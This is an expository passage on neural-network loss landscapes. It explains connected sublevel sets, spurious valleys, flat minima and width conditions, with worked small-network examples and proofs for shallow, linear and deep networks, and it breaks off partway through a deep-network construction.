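# Connected Sublevel Sets in Neural-Network Training Losses, and What They Mean for Training from Any Starting Point

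## What a connected sublevel set is and what it rules out

Training a neural network means searching for parameter values that make the training loss small. The training loss is the network's average error on a set of N examples, as a function of the parameters. We can picture it as a landscape in which each location is a parameter setting and the height is the loss there. Gradient descent, the standard training method, takes small steps downhill using only the slope at its current location, so in a landscape full of separate hollows it could easily settle in one where the loss is still high. Large networks nevertheless tend to train well, and some deep learning theory tries to explain this by the shape of the landscape.

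A sublevel set contains every parameter setting whose loss is at or below a chosen value α. It is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a continuous path along which the loss never exceeds α. Nguyen (2019) proved in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* that every sublevel set is connected for a class of deep networks whose first hidden layer has at least twice as many neurons as there are training samples. Nguyen also warned that connectedness does not ensure that gradient descent reaches the lowest loss from every starting point.

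### A small network and its loss

Take a feedforward network (one in which signals only travel from input to output) with a single hidden layer. Each of its n neurons multiplies the input vector x by a weight vector w, adds a number b called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed function σ, the activation function. The network's output is a weighted sum of what the neurons produce:

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ)

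The parameters θ are all the w's, b's and v's, and n is the width of the layer. A deeper network feeds the outputs of one hidden layer into the next.

The ReLU activation function, σ(z) = max(z, 0), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Leaky ReLU also leaves positive numbers unchanged but multiplies negative ones by a small positive slope a, such as 0.01. Leaky ReLU is strictly increasing and takes every real value, so it has an inverse, whereas ReLU sends every negative number to zero and has none. Several theorems hold for one function and not the other, and the one-neuron example below shows a difference between them.

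Running all N samples through the hidden layer gives a matrix F of features, with one row per sample and one column per neuron. The outputs are Fv, and the training loss is Φ(θ) = φ(Fv), where φ is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. Squared error is convex in the outputs, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. If the hidden layer stays fixed, the outputs are linear in v, so the loss is convex in v, a fact that most proofs in this field use.

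The loss stops being convex once the hidden weights are trained too, because the model then multiplies parameters by each other. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example, the loss (vw − 1)². It is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0), and a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The same problem occurs many times in larger networks, because swapping two neurons leaves the output unchanged and so creates a copy of every good solution elsewhere in parameter space.

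### Sets, valleys, barriers and minima

The sublevel set at α is {θ : Φ(θ) ≤ α}, and the level set at α is {θ : Φ(θ) = α}. Some early papers call the sublevel set a "level set", including *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* (Freeman and Bruna, 2016).

Here, a set is "connected" if any two of its points can be joined by a path that stays in the set. Topologists call this path-connected and use "connected" for a weaker condition, that the set does not split into two separated parts (Josz and Li, 2023, *Certifying the absence of spurious local minima at infinity*). For the sublevel sets of a ReLU or leaky-ReLU network with squared error, the two conditions are equivalent because these sets can be described by polynomial equations and inequalities.

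A set that is not connected splits into several connected pieces. Nguyen calls a piece of the strict sublevel set {θ : Φ(θ) < α} a local valley, and a bad one if the loss inside it cannot get arbitrarily close to the loss's lowest value. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) uses the ordinary sublevel set instead and calls a piece a spurious valley if it contains no global minimum. Nguyen's strict inequality makes every valley an open set with positive volume, so a proof can always find a typical, non-degenerate point inside. Nguyen takes the lowest value of φ over all conceivable outputs, including outputs the network may be too small to produce. Below, "lowest value" means the infimum of Φ over the parameters, the greatest number that the loss never goes under. The two values are equal for networks wide enough to produce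 any outputs on the training samples.

The barrier between two parameter settings measures how much the loss has to rise on the way from one to the other. Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, defines it by taking the highest loss on each continuous path between the two settings, subtracting the higher of the two endpoint losses, and taking the infimum over all such paths. There may be no path that achieves this infimum.

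A point θ is a local minimum if no point in some small ball around it has a lower loss. It is strict if every other point in some such ball has a higher loss, and non-strict if some other points arbitrarily close by have the same loss, as on the floor of a flat-bottomed trough. It is global if no point anywhere has a lower loss.

### One neuron, worked in full

Let σ be leaky ReLU with slope a on the negative side. The network has one neuron and no bias, and there is one training sample with input 1 and target 1. That leaves two parameters and the loss

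Φ(v, w) = (vσ(w) − 1)².

The fit is perfect when vσ(w) = 1. For positive w, this means v = 1/w. For negative w, σ(w) = aw, so v = 1/(aw), which is also negative. The perfect fits form two separate curves, one with both parameters positive and one with both negative.

Suppose α is below 1. Then Φ ≤ α exactly when vσ(w) lies between 1 − √α and 1 + √α, both of which are positive. Since σ(w) has the same sign as w, v and w must also have the same sign. For each positive w, v can take any value from (1 − √α)/w to (1 + √α)/w, and these intervals together form a single curved band. The negative values of w give another band. Any path between the bands must cross w = 0, where the output is 0 and the loss is 1, which is more than α, so the sublevel set has two pieces.

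Now let α be 1 or more. From any point in the sublevel set, we can keep w fixed and shrink v to zero. The output then moves in a straight line to 0. Because the loss is convex in the output, it never exceeds the larger of its starting value and 1, and both are at most α. Once v is zero, w no longer affects the output, so we can shrink w to zero without changing the loss. A path inside the set therefore joins every point to the origin, so the set is connected.

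Every path between the perfect fits (1, 1) and (−1, −1/a) crosses w = 0, where the network outputs zero and the loss is 1. The loss never exceeds 1 on the path that first takes v to 0, then w from 1 to −1/a, then v to −1. The barrier between the two fits is therefore exactly 1.

### From connectedness to minima

If every sublevel set is connected, the loss has no bad valleys. Any two points with loss below α both lie in the sublevel set at the larger of their two losses. That set is connected and the loss on it stays below α, so {θ : Φ(θ) < α} is a single connected piece. This piece contains points with loss as close to the infimum as one likes, so it is not a bad valley. Connected sublevel sets also imply that all global minima lie in one valley, as Nguyen (2021) points out in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*.

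The leaky-ReLU neuron shows that the converse is false. Its sublevel sets below 1 are disconnected, yet it has no bad valley, because each piece contains perfect fits. If w is not zero, moving v straight to 1/σ(w) with w fixed lowers the loss all the way, because the loss is convex in v and has its minimum there. If w is zero, the output is zero for every v, so v can move to 1 at constant loss, and raising w to 1 then gives a perfect fit. Freeman and Bruna made the same point more generally: isolated minima can all have the same loss, as happens when they are copies of each other under a symmetry such as exchanging neurons. They called that position brittle, since one would have to account for every minimum, possibly exponentially many, and check that their losses are equal.

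If a loss has no bad valleys, every strict local minimum is global. *On the Loss Landscape of a Class of Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, 2018) gives the full argument. Suppose θ₀ is a strict local minimum whose loss is above the infimum. Then θ₀ has the lowest loss in some ball around it, and every other point in the ball has a higher loss. Let S be a smaller sphere centered at θ₀ inside this ball. S is closed and bounded, so the loss has a minimum value on it, and that value is greater than Φ(θ₀). Let β be halfway between that value and Φ(θ₀). The connected component of {θ : Φ(θ) < β} that contains θ₀ cannot cross S, because the loss is above β everywhere on S. The component therefore stays inside S, where the loss is never below Φ(θ₀), so it is a bad valley.

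For ReLU networks, a theorem that excludes bad valleys is informative, but its corollary that there are no strict minima adds nothing. Venturi and colleagues observe that these networks never have strict minima. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so the loss is constant along a curve through the point. (If the incoming weights and bias are all zero, or the outgoing weights are, the others can change freely without affecting the output.) This is true of networks of any width, including those with bad valleys. Even the bottom of a bad valley is flat in some direction, so the absence of strict minima does not imply the absence of bad valleys.

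### Flat minima survive

If ordinary ReLU replaces leaky ReLU in the one-neuron example, the loss becomes (v·max(w, 0) − 1)². For α below 1, the sublevel set is one band instead of two, because v and w must now both be positive. For α of 1 or more, the set is connected because v can be shrunk to zero, as before. Every sublevel set is therefore connected. But the output is zero and the loss is 1 wherever w is negative, so every point in that half of the plane is a non-strict local minimum, even though the lowest loss is 0. Josz and Li use this function as an example of a landscape without spurious valleys that still contains a bad flat region.

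The leaky ReLU neuron has no bad minima even though its sublevel sets are disconnected, while the ordinary ReLU neuron has connected sublevel sets and a half-plane of bad minima. Gradient descent cannot move from those minima because the gradient there is zero. Sun and colleagues report a criterion that explains the difference: this one-neuron loss has a non-global local minimum exactly when the activation function has a local maximum or minimum at a point where its value is zero. ReLU meets this criterion because it is zero, and therefore flat, on the entire negative axis.

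In a landscape with no bad valleys, a flat region like this must have an exit where the loss can start to decrease. For the ReLU neuron, the exit is the half-line where w = 0 and v is positive, because a small increase in w from there lowers the loss. *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (Li, Ding and Sun, 2018) illustrates flat regions with and without exits using two curves, each with a raised plateau. One plateau has higher loss on both sides, and the other has a downward slope at one edge. Every interior point of either plateau is a non-global local minimum, but only the enclosed plateau is what the paper calls a basin, a closed and bounded set with strictly higher loss everywhere just around it. The absence of bad valleys rules out such basins unless they contain a global minimum, but it allows the open plateau.

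A loss can have bad local minima, meaning ones that are not global, even if a strictly descending path leads to a global minimum from every point after an arbitrarily small nudge. The field long overlooked this. Sun and colleagues recount a classical theorem that a one-hidden-layer network with sigmoid (smooth, S-shaped) activations and at least as many neurons as samples has no bad local minima. The proof established that such paths exist, then wrongly concluded that bad local minima could not. For a counterexample to that inference, take one neuron with the activation function φ(z) = −(z − 1)²/8 and the loss (1 − vφ(w))². At v = w = 1, the output is 0 and the loss is 1. Near that point v is positive, so the output is never positive and the loss is never below 1, which makes the point a local minimum. But after nudging w to 1 + δ, one can lower v to −8/δ², and the loss falls to zero along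 the way. A smaller nudge puts this solution further away. The theorem itself is also false, with counterexamples for any three or more distinct one-dimensional inputs and suitably chosen targets.

A strictly decreasing path from the point itself, without first perturbing it, would rule out flat minima. Freeman and Bruna, and Venturi and colleagues, both call this the stronger property. Such a path passes through lower points arbitrarily close to the start, whereas a local minimum has no lower points in its immediate neighborhood.

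### Valleys that run off to infinity

The proof about strict minima needed a sphere, which is bounded. Valleys do not have to be. Nguyen's 2019 paper includes a sketch of a function whose every local minimum is global but which has a bad valley at each end of the axis. A formula with this shape is

g(x) = 1 + (2x² − 1)e^(−x²).

The loss is 0 at x = 0, rises to about 1.45 at x = ±1.22, then falls towards 1 as x moves further from 0. Its only local minimum is the global one. But at α = 1.2 the sublevel set has three pieces, and the loss stays above 1 in the two outer ones. Neither outer piece contains a minimum or any other point with zero slope. Gradient descent with small steps from x = 3 moves outwards indefinitely.

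Exponential tails may look contrived, but an ordinary polynomial loss can do the same. Josz and Li consider a small matrix-completion problem, in which one looks for two vectors whose products match three given entries of a matrix:

f = (x₁y₁ − 1)² + (x₂y₁ − 1)² + (x₂y₂ − 1)².

Solving for all points with zero gradient shows that the only local minima are global, with value 0, and that every other such point is a saddle with a downhill direction. Even so, 3 of 10 runs of gradient descent from random starting points failed, with the parameters heading for infinity. A bad valley explains these failures. Wherever x₂ = 0 or y₁ = 0, two of the three terms equal 1, so f is at least 2. A path that keeps f below 2 therefore cannot change the sign of x₂ or y₁. If the two have opposite signs, the middle term is greater than 1 and stays so along any such path. The loss in that region can approach 1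 as x₂ shrinks to zero and y₂ grows, but it cannot go lower. Classical tests based on the gradient and second derivatives cannot detect this valley because it contains no bad local minimum.

A descending path can also go to infinity without being in a valley. For the loss (xyz − 1)², which comes from a linear network with three layers of one neuron each, Sun and colleagues give the sequence x = −1/k, y = √k, z = 1/k. As k grows, y goes to infinity while the loss falls towards 1 and stays above it. No valley encloses this path, because from any point on it, increasing x through zero would keep lowering the loss until it reached 0. The absence of bad valleys therefore guarantees that a path down towards the lowest loss exists, but other descending paths can still go to infinity at a higher loss.

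Something similar occurs in trained networks. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with smooth activation functions on regression tasks from standard random starting weights. A substantial share of the runs entered what they call channels, where the outgoing weights of two neurons grow without limit in opposite directions, their incoming weights become equal, and the loss keeps falling extremely slowly. Without close inspection, such a run appears to have settled in an ordinary flat minimum. The researchers hypothesise that the channels lead to local minima at infinity. Losses in the channels were about the same as at the finite minima that other runs reached. These results do not settle whether a channel is surrounded on all sides by higher loss, as the definition of a bad valley requires.

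### Good stationary points do not make a connected set

If every stationary point (a point with zero gradient) is a global minimum, the loss has no saddles, bad local minima, or flat regions above the minimum loss. This condition guarantees connected sublevel sets for a function on a line, but not in general. On a line, two separate minima must have a hump between them, and the top of the hump would be a stationary point that is not a global minimum.

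In two dimensions it is not enough. Thoma, Shen and He (2026), in *On the Connectedness of Sublevel Sets in Invex Optimization*, give the function

f(x, y) = (y² − 1)² / (1 + e^(−x)).

The slope of f in the x direction is (y² − 1)² times a positive factor, so it is zero only where y = 1 or y = −1. On those two lines f is 0, its lowest value. Every stationary point is therefore a global minimum, but the global minima form two separate parallel lines.

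Only the sublevel set at level 0 is disconnected, though. As x goes to −∞, the factor 1/(1 + e^(−x)) shrinks to zero and flattens the ridge between the lines. The top of the ridge, at y = 0, is below 0.01 once x is less than about −4.6. For any positive α, a path can go far enough to the left, cross there and come back without exceeding α. The barrier between a point on one line and a point on the other is an infimum over paths, so it is 0 even though no path achieves it. A theorem that barriers are zero, or that they shrink to zero as networks widen, therefore does not by itself imply that the set of global minima is connected. The leaky-ReLU neuron has its pass at the origin, at a height of 1, but here the pass is at infinity, where there is no stationary point. Thoma and colleagues recover connectedness by requiring the function to increase at infinity, which lets them apply a mountain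 pass theorem.

### Staying below α and never going up

If a sublevel set is connected, any two points in it can be joined by a path along which the loss stays at or below α. The loss can rise and fall along this path, and it usually has to rise somewhere, because no path to a point with higher loss can be non-increasing. A common way to prove connectedness is to build a non-increasing path from each of the two points to a common endpoint, then follow the first path forward and the second in reverse.

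For training, the relevant paths are those that begin at the starting point and never go up. Venturi and colleagues define the absence of spurious valleys as the existence, from every θ, of a continuous path to a global minimum along which the loss never increases. Such paths rule out spurious valleys because a path that never rises stays in the connected piece of the sublevel set where it started. But the loss may stay level along the path, possibly for a long way. For example, a corollary in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) covers a model whose loss depends on the parameters only through a polynomial map. From any setting at which that map has not reached its target, the corollary gives a non-increasing path to a strictly lower loss. According to an accompanying remark, the level stretch may leave every neighbourhood of the starting point, so non-global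 local minima remain possible. The half-plane of the ReLU neuron is another example. From w = −100, w has to increase by 100 at constant loss before any descent begins, and gradient descent does not move from there because the gradient is zero.

Cross-entropy needs a further adjustment. For one sample and two classes it is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the margin by which the output favours the correct class. This is positive for every z and approaches 0 only as z goes to infinity. The infimum of the training loss may therefore be 0 without any parameter setting attaining it. In that case there is no global minimum, and every valley would be spurious under a definition that requires a non-spurious valley to contain one. Nguyen and colleagues therefore guarantee only that from any point there is a continuous path on which the loss never increases and gets arbitrarily close to 0. Such a path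 still reaches a network that classifies every training sample correctly. Once the average loss over N samples is below log(2)/N, the loss on each sample is below log 2, which means that the network gives the correct class a probability above one half. With 50,000 samples, the threshold for the average loss is about 0.000014.

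## Proofs for networks with one hidden layer and for linear networks

Most proofs that wide networks have no bad valleys, or have connected sublevel sets, construct a path from an arbitrary parameter setting to a better one without raising the loss along the way. For a network with one hidden layer, these paths are built almost entirely from three kinds of moves, which all rely on the outputs Fv being linear in the output weights v.

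Suppose one neuron is redundant, meaning that its column in the feature matrix F is a linear combination of other neurons' columns, for example F₃ = 2F₁ − F₂. We can then shift its contribution to neurons 1 and 2. As the outgoing weight v₃ moves steadily from c to zero, we add 2c to v₁ and subtract c from v₂ at proportional rates. This keeps the output on every training sample, and therefore the loss, constant along the path. At the end, neuron 3 is inactive because its outgoing weight is zero.

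An inactive neuron contributes nothing to the output, whatever its incoming weights are. Those weights can therefore move continuously to any values without changing the loss, including values that make the neuron compute a feature the rest of the layer lacks.

The remaining move keeps the hidden weights fixed and changes the output weights in a straight line from v to another value v′. The loss is convex in v, so along this line it never exceeds the larger of its two end values. If v′ minimizes the loss for the current hidden weights, the loss never rises.

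### A second neuron joins the two perfect fits

The leaky-ReLU network with one neuron had a barrier of 1 between its perfect fits (v, w) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1/a), because w had to pass through zero. With a second neuron, the output on the single training sample is v₁σ(w₁) + v₂σ(w₂). The following path joins the two fits, with both of the new neuron's weights at zero at the start and end.

| Point | v₁ | w₁ | v₂ | w₂ | How the path gets here |
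|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | start |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/a | w₂ moves while neuron 2 is inactive |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1/a | neuron 2 takes over the output |
| 4 | 0 | −1/a | −1 | −1/a | w₁ moves while neuron 1 is inactive |
| 5 | −1 | −1/a | 0 | −1/a | neuron 1 takes the output back |
| 6 | −1 | −1/a | 0 | 0 | w₂ returns to zero |

The output could change only during the two handovers, from point 2 to point 3 and from point 4 to point 5. A fraction t of the way from point 2 to point 3, the output is (1 − t)·1 + (−t)·(−1) = 1, because σ(−1/a) = −1. Between points 4 and 5, both neurons have the feature −1 and their output weights add up to −1, so the output is again 1. The loss is therefore zero along the whole path, and the barrier is gone. The weight w₁ still passes through zero between points 3 and 4, but neuron 2 produces the entire output there.

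One neuron is enough to fit this sample perfectly. The second can maintain the network's output while the first neuron's weights change along the path.

### Intrinsic dimension

The number of neurons that guarantees enough room for such manoeuvres depends on how many different features the neurons can compute. Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018) measure this as a dimension in *Neural Networks with Finite Intrinsic Dimension have no Spurious Valleys*, the first version of their paper on spurious valleys. A neuron with incoming weights w computes the function σ(w·x) of the input x, where a bias counts as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The functions for all possible w span a vector space. Its dimension q is the network's intrinsic dimension, which later versions of the paper call the upper intrinsic dimension.

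Let d be the number of inputs. If σ(z) = z, every neuron computes a linear function and q = d. If σ(z) = z² and d = 2, a neuron computes

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² = w₁²x₁² + 2w₁w₂x₁x₂ + w₂²x₂²,

which combines three monomials, so q = 3. For d inputs the count is d(d + 1)/2. More generally, for a polynomial activation without a constant term, q is the number of monomials in d variables whose degree occurs in the polynomial. The activation z + z³ with 10 inputs gives 10 + 220 = 230. For ReLU neurons with biases q is infinite, because each neuron's function has a kink and there is no limit to the number of places where the kinks can be.

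The theorem is that the squared-error loss has no bad valleys if q is finite and the width is at least q. This holds for both the training loss and the population loss, which is the expected error over the data distribution.

To prove this, let r be the number of linearly independent functions among those that the neurons compute at an arbitrary starting point. If r is less than q, the layer has more than r neurons, so at least one is redundant and can be made inactive. All possible neurons together span q dimensions, so some choice of incoming weights gives a function outside the r-dimensional space that the layer now covers. Changing the inactive neuron's incoming weights to these gives the layer r + 1 independent functions. Repeating these steps raises the number to q without changing the loss.

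At this stage the output weights alone can produce every function in the q-dimensional space, and no parameter setting can produce a function outside it. The best output weights for these hidden weights therefore give the lowest loss the network can reach. Moving the output weights in a straight line to those values completes the path. The same construction works with cross-entropy, though the path may only approach the infimum.

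As Venturi and colleagues observe, a linear model on q fixed features could represent the same functions, and its loss would be convex. The theorem adds that training the features as well creates no bad valleys once the network is wide enough to match that linear model.

A training loss depends only on the functions' values on the N samples. Each function can therefore be treated as a list of N numbers, so q is at most N. Width N is therefore enough to exclude bad valleys for any continuous activation function, including ReLU and sigmoid. The result also holds when the network cannot fit the data perfectly. For example, if two samples have the same input but different targets, the lowest loss is above zero, and the path leads down to that value.

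### Twice the dimension

The 2018 version also claims that there is only one global valley at width 2q. Together with the absence of bad valleys, this makes every sublevel set connected. The abstract of the published version, Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2019), *Spurious Valleys in One-hidden-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, mentions only the absence of spurious valleys, but the stronger claim is correct, and the same three moves prove it for any convex loss.

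Let A and B be two parameter settings with loss at most α. At A, we choose a largest possible set of neurons whose functions are linearly independent. This set has at most q neurons, and every neuron outside it is redundant, so we make the neurons outside it inactive. We do the same at B. Next, we want the active neurons of A to occupy different positions in the layer from those of B.

Suppose the active neurons of A and B share s positions. Together they occupy at most 2q − s positions, which leaves at least s neurons that are inactive in both networks. For each shared position, we copy the incoming weights of A's neuron to one of these spare neurons and then transfer its output weight, as we did from neuron 1 to neuron 2 in the example. Once A and B share no active positions, we give A's inactive neurons in B's active positions the incoming weights they have in B. Then, in B, we give every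 neuron outside those positions the incoming weights it has in A.

Neither loss has changed, and the two networks now differ only in their output weights. Along the straight line between those weights, the loss never exceeds the larger of the two end values, which is at most α, so A and B lie in the same connected piece. The proof in the 2018 paper shuffles neurons in a similar way, but between two global minima.

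The leaky-ReLU example shows why the width must exceed q. With one training sample, q = 1. At width 1, the loss has no bad valleys but its lower sublevel sets are disconnected. At width 2, every sublevel set is connected. For larger training sets, Nguyen's 2021 note lowers the required width from 2N to N + 1. Nguyen's 2019 paper also shows that the loss of a deep network has no bad valleys if one hidden layer has more than N neurons.

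### Why the finite-sample proof is a weak explanation

Venturi and colleagues caution that their own proof for width N "illustrates the danger" of studying the training loss of overparametrised networks, because the proof bypasses the geometric and algebraic properties that matter for the population loss.

The proof essentially relies on the fact that N neurons with independent features can reproduce any N numbers, regardless of how the targets relate to the inputs. It therefore also applies to randomly assigned labels, which a network can fit without learning anything useful about new data. A continuous data distribution has no finite number of points to match, so a proof has to use the activation function itself. This works for polynomial activations because their q is finite over the whole input space. For activations with infinite q, the published version proves that some data distributions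 produce spurious valleys at every width.

The paper also states that its results are not informative about how gradient descent performs. This is because, in the construction, neither making a neuron inactive nor then moving it changes the loss, so the slope does not steer gradient descent toward either step.

If a network has two ordinary ReLU neurons without biases and its only training sample has input 1 and target 1, then q = 1 and the width is 2q, so every sublevel set is connected. But the flat region of bad minima from the one-neuron case remains wherever w₁ and w₂ are both negative. The path in the proof leaves this region by shrinking v₂ to zero, moving w₂ to 1, and then raising v₂ to 1. The loss falls only in the last step.

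### Quadratic activations need fewer neurons

The intrinsic dimension can overstate the width that a network needs. With σ(z) = z² and a single output, the network computes

f(x) = v₁(w₁·x)² + … + vₙ(wₙ·x)² = xᵀAx, where A = v₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + vₙwₙwₙᵀ.

Here A is a symmetric d × d matrix, and the squared error is convex in A. The general theorem requires d(d + 1)/2 neurons, one for each independent entry of A. But every symmetric matrix is the sum of d terms λeeᵀ, where the vectors e are perpendicular unit eigenvectors and each λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. So d neurons can represent any such A if their input weight vectors point along its eigenvectors.

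Venturi and colleagues use this to show that a network of width 2d + 1 has no bad valleys for any data distribution. With 10 inputs, this width is 21 neurons, compared with 55 under the general bound. With 100 inputs, it is 201 compared with 5,050. The general bound is smaller for three inputs or fewer. The first version of the paper proved the result for widths above 4d and remarked that the factor 4 could be reduced to 2.

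The 21 neurons may compute linearly independent functions, and then none is redundant in the earlier sense. The proof therefore has to change the incoming weights of neurons while they are still active. It first rescales each neuron so that its output weight is 1, −1 or 0, moving the size of the output weight into the incoming weights.

The key step makes one neuron inactive without changing the network's output. Suppose there is one input and two neurons whose output weights are both 1. The output is (w₁² + w₂²)x², which depends only on the distance of the point (w₁, w₂) from the origin. Rotating this point from (3, 4) to (0, 5) therefore leaves the output unchanged, and the first neuron no longer contributes. With d inputs, a similar rotation works on any group of more than d neurons whose output weights have the same sign. It can bring one neuron's incoming weights to zero without altering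 the group's joint contribution to A. If all 2d + 1 neurons are active, more than d of them must have output weights of the same sign, so such a group exists. Otherwise, at least one neuron is already inactive.

The free neuron moves to an eigenvector of A. The other neurons' components along that eigenvector then shrink gradually to zero, while the free neuron's output weight changes to compensate exactly. The other neurons now all lie in the remaining d − 1 dimensions, where the procedure repeats. At the end, d neurons represent all of A, one along each eigenvector, and d + 1 neurons are unused. Next, d of the unused neurons move to the eigenvectors of the best possible matrix. Interpolating the output weights then moves A in a straight line to that matrix, and the loss does not rise along this line.

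Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee had already shown that quadratic networks of width 2d have no bad local minima, but only when the output weights are fixed. Venturi and colleagues left the extension to higher-degree polynomials, where tensors replace the matrix A, for future work.

### Linear networks

In a linear network σ(z) = z, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and the output is W_{K+1}···W₁x. The network can only compute linear functions, however deep it is, but its loss is still non-convex in the weights. Since q = d, the general theorem covers one hidden layer with at least d neurons. For squared error, Venturi and colleagues prove that linear networks of any depth and any layer widths have no bad valleys.

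Narrow networks are the hard case because a hidden layer of n neurons limits the product of the weight matrices to rank at most n, and matrices of limited rank do not form a convex set. For example, the diagonal matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) both have rank 1, but their average has rank 2. A straight line between the functions computed by two good solutions can therefore pass through functions that the network cannot compute.

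The proof for linear networks uses rotations. A linear network with one hidden layer computes UWx. If W has full rank and U always takes the value that minimizes the loss for the current W, the loss depends only on the subspace that the rows of W span.

Suppose there are two uncorrelated inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, the target is (2x₁, x₂), and the hidden layer has a single neuron. If the neuron's weight vector w makes an angle φ with the x₁ axis, the best output weights leave a loss of 1 + 3sin²φ. At φ = 90° the network reproduces x₂ and ignores x₁, for a loss of 4. Turning w towards the x₁ axis steadily lowers the loss to 1, the lowest possible with one neuron. In general, the proof turns the subspace spanned by the hidden neurons' weight vectors towards the directions that reduce the loss most, one direction at a time, without raising the loss. For a deeper network, it splits the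 product of the weight matrices at the narrowest hidden layer, applies this path to the two factors, and shows that the individual matrices can change continuously so that their products follow the path.

Connected sublevel sets require some width. Freeman and Bruna prove that every sublevel set of a deep linear network is connected if each hidden layer has more neurons than the smaller of the input and output dimensions. Their result covers both the training loss and the population loss with squared error, and it requires no assumption about the rank of the weights or the data.

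The condition requiring "more" hidden neurons cannot be weakened to "at least as many". For example, a linear network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output has the loss (vw − 1)², whose sublevel sets at levels below 1 have two pieces, as for the leaky-ReLU neuron. Adding a second hidden neuron connects the two pieces along the path in the table above, with a = 1.

The same obstruction exists at larger sizes. Suppose a network has d inputs, d hidden neurons and d outputs, the training inputs span all d dimensions, and the target is an invertible linear function of them. A perfect fit then requires UW to equal an invertible matrix, so W must be invertible. The determinant of W cannot change sign without passing through zero, where W is not invertible. Therefore, no continuous path of perfect fits connects those where W has a positive determinant to those where it has a negative one.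 The linear-network proof in the first version of Venturi and colleagues' paper ends with a remark that the same procedure gives connected sublevel sets at every width. These examples refute that remark, and a later version of the proof omits it.

### Fewer neurons than samples

Width N is sufficient for nonlinear networks in general, which raises the question of whether a much smaller width would do. Li and colleagues study this question using basins, which, unlike valleys, are always bounded. Ruling out only bad basins guarantees less than ruling out bad valleys, so for one hidden layer of width N, their positive theorem is weaker than that of Venturi and colleagues. However, it also covers deeper networks. If the last hidden layer has at least N neurons and the inputs are distinct and non-zero, the loss has no bad basins for any convex loss function, any continuous activations and any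 widths of the earlier layers.

Their proof changes the hidden weights slightly instead of moving an inactive neuron a long way. For a class of smooth activations that includes the sigmoid, an arbitrarily small change makes the last layer's features span all N dimensions. Moving the output weights along a straight line then lowers the loss steadily towards its infimum.

Not every activation allows this. With one input, two samples and the activation z², the second neuron's features are always a multiple of the first's, whatever the weights. Li and colleagues treat such functions, and ReLU, as limits of the well-behaved ones. If the loss in the limit had a bad basin, the loss around the basin would exceed the loss at the bottom by some fixed amount. A close enough well-behaved approximation would keep a gap and so have a bad basin too, which is impossible. The argument requires the basin to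 be bounded, because the loss around a basin that extends to infinity can approach the loss at the bottom, and then no approximation is guaranteed to preserve the gap.

The guarantee can fail below width N. Li and colleagues show that for networks with a single input and any width under N, some choice of targets and activation function produces a bad basin. The width at which basins disappear depends on the activation. ReLU and leaky ReLU networks have no strict basins at any width, because rescaling a neuron traces a curve of constant loss that runs off to infinity, and a bounded basin would have to contain the whole curve. The absence of strict basins therefore can't be used to tell wide ReLU networks from narrow ones.

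Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Golestani (2020), in *Bounds on Over-Parameterization for Guaranteed Existence of Descent Paths*, supply the missing result for ReLU. They study one hidden layer of n neurons with squared error and show that some training sets with N ≥ n + 2d − 2 samples produce bad local minima of positive curvature, meaning that the loss strictly increases in every direction nearby. Rescaling a ReLU neuron never changes the loss, so this can hold only if rescaling is ruled out, for instance by fixing the sizes of the output weights. No descent path leads from such a minimum to a global minimum.

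Together with the theorem for width N, this result nearly settles how wide a network must be to guarantee a non-increasing path to the lowest loss for every training set. With 1,000 samples and 10 inputs, a ReLU network of width 1,000 always has such a path from any starting point. At width 982 or below, some training set of that size leaves certain starting points without one. Only widths 983 to 999 remain undecided. When the inputs are few, a guarantee that makes no assumptions about the data therefore requires the width to grow almost one for one with the number of samples. But the lower bound shows only that bad training sets exist, not how often ordinary data produce such minima.

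## Proofs for deep networks

In a network with one hidden layer, only the output weights lie above the features, and the loss is convex in them. In a deep network, a change in the first layer passes through further nonlinear layers before it reaches the output, and the loss is no longer convex in the weights above the first layer. Intrinsic dimension is little help here because, according to Nguyen's 2019 paper, extending it to several layers would require the number of neurons to grow exponentially with depth. Nguyen instead first proves connectedness for training inputs for which the first layer alone can produce any output. One wide layer can then turn arbitrary training inputs into inputs of that kind.

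### Solving for the first layer

Let X be the matrix of training inputs, with one row per sample, and let Wₖ be the matrix of weights into layer k. Without biases, the features are F₁ = σ(XW₁), F₂ = σ(F₁W₂) and so on, and the output is the last hidden layer's features times the last weight matrix. Nguyen's basic theorem assumes that the rows of X are linearly independent and that the activation function is strictly monotonic and takes every real value, as leaky ReLU does. It also assumes that each hidden layer is strictly narrower than the one before it and that the last hidden layer is wider than the output. Under these conditions, every sublevel set is connected for any convex loss φ.

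Suppose the network has three weight matrices, and W₂ and W₃ have full rank. We want it to produce some chosen matrix of outputs G, and we may change only W₁. The calculation runs backwards from the output:

1. W₃ has more rows than columns, so it has a left inverse W₃†, a matrix for which W₃†W₃ is the identity. Setting F₂ = GW₃† gives F₂W₃ = G.
2. The second layer outputs this F₂ if its neurons receive σ⁻¹(F₂) as their total input. They do if F₁ = σ⁻¹(F₂)W₂†.
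3. X has independent rows, so it has a right inverse X†, for which XX† is the identity. Setting W₁ = X†σ⁻¹(F₁) gives XW₁ = σ⁻¹(F₁), so the first layer outputs F₁.

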